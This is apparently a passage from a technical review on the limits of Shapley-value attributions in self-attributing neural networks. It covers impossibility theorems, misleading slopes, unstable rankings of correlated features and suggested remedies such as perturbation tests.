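The proof requires that the feature can vary continuously in a neighbourhood of its current value and that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine any local behaviour with different behaviour further away, which ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size can do. The proof doesn't rely on interactions between features, since every function in the table uses only one, so ViaSHAP's penalty on interactions gives no protection.

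Computing the attributions inside the network does not avoid the problem either. The shallow Shapley Explanation Network can represent such curves, up to a constant, and its exact Shapley values do not show their slopes. HarsanyiNet with an exact gate is more restricted, because its function of a single feature is a straight line on each side of the baseline if there are no added constants. But its attributions can still mislead when a unit covers two features. For example, a unit that computes −x₁ + 3x₂ outputs 2 at (1, 1) and gives each feature an attribution of 1, even though raising x₁ lowers the output.

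The theorem only partly applies to SASANet. SASANet approximates the conditional game, which can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use if that feature correlates with one it does use. This violates Bilodeau and colleagues' linearity condition. When features are independent, however, the conditional and marginal games are the same, so the same difficulty arises.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so one could object that such failures may be rare among trained networks, which are not selected to mislead their users. Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this objection by also proving failures on average over a distribution of polynomial models, and they report failures in experiments on eight tabular and image datasets. Attributions may still be informative for some trained networks, but the burden of proof is on anyone who uses Shapley values to predict the effect of a change.

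A more convincing reply is that each attribution in the table correctly gives the difference between the output at 2 and the output at 0, and the mistake is to interpret that difference as a slope. But people do make this kind of inference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival estimate. A Shapley value can also be zero because positive and negative contributions cancel, as they did for x₁ in the branching classifier.

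Extra information can solve the problem without changing the attributions. In a neural additive model, for example, the attributions don't show the slope either, but the reader can see it on the full curve for each feature. For less restricted networks, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know, then running the model on inputs changed to test it. Testing one increase and one decrease in each of the 28 Higgs features would take only 56 runs. For very small changes, the gradient gives the answer directly.

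*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, and does not refer to the sum of the attributions. The proof relies on the Rashomon property, which here means that equally good models can rank the features in opposite ways. If one network relies on x₁ and another on its near-duplicate x₂, no single ranking can be faithful to both.

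The size of the disagreement depends on the type of model. For gradient-boosted trees, *The Attribution Impossibility* derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the attributions of two features with correlation ρ, or about 5.3 when ρ = 0.9. For the Lasso, which may drop one of the features, the ratio is infinite.

Retraining a self-attributing network from a different random start could reverse the ranking of two correlated features, even if every attribution were an exact Shapley value. Averaging several networks can make the ranking more stable. Because Shapley values are linear, averaging exact attributions gives exact attributions for the ensemble, provided all the networks use the same rule for missing features. However, the averaged attributions may not match the computation of any one network in the ensemble.
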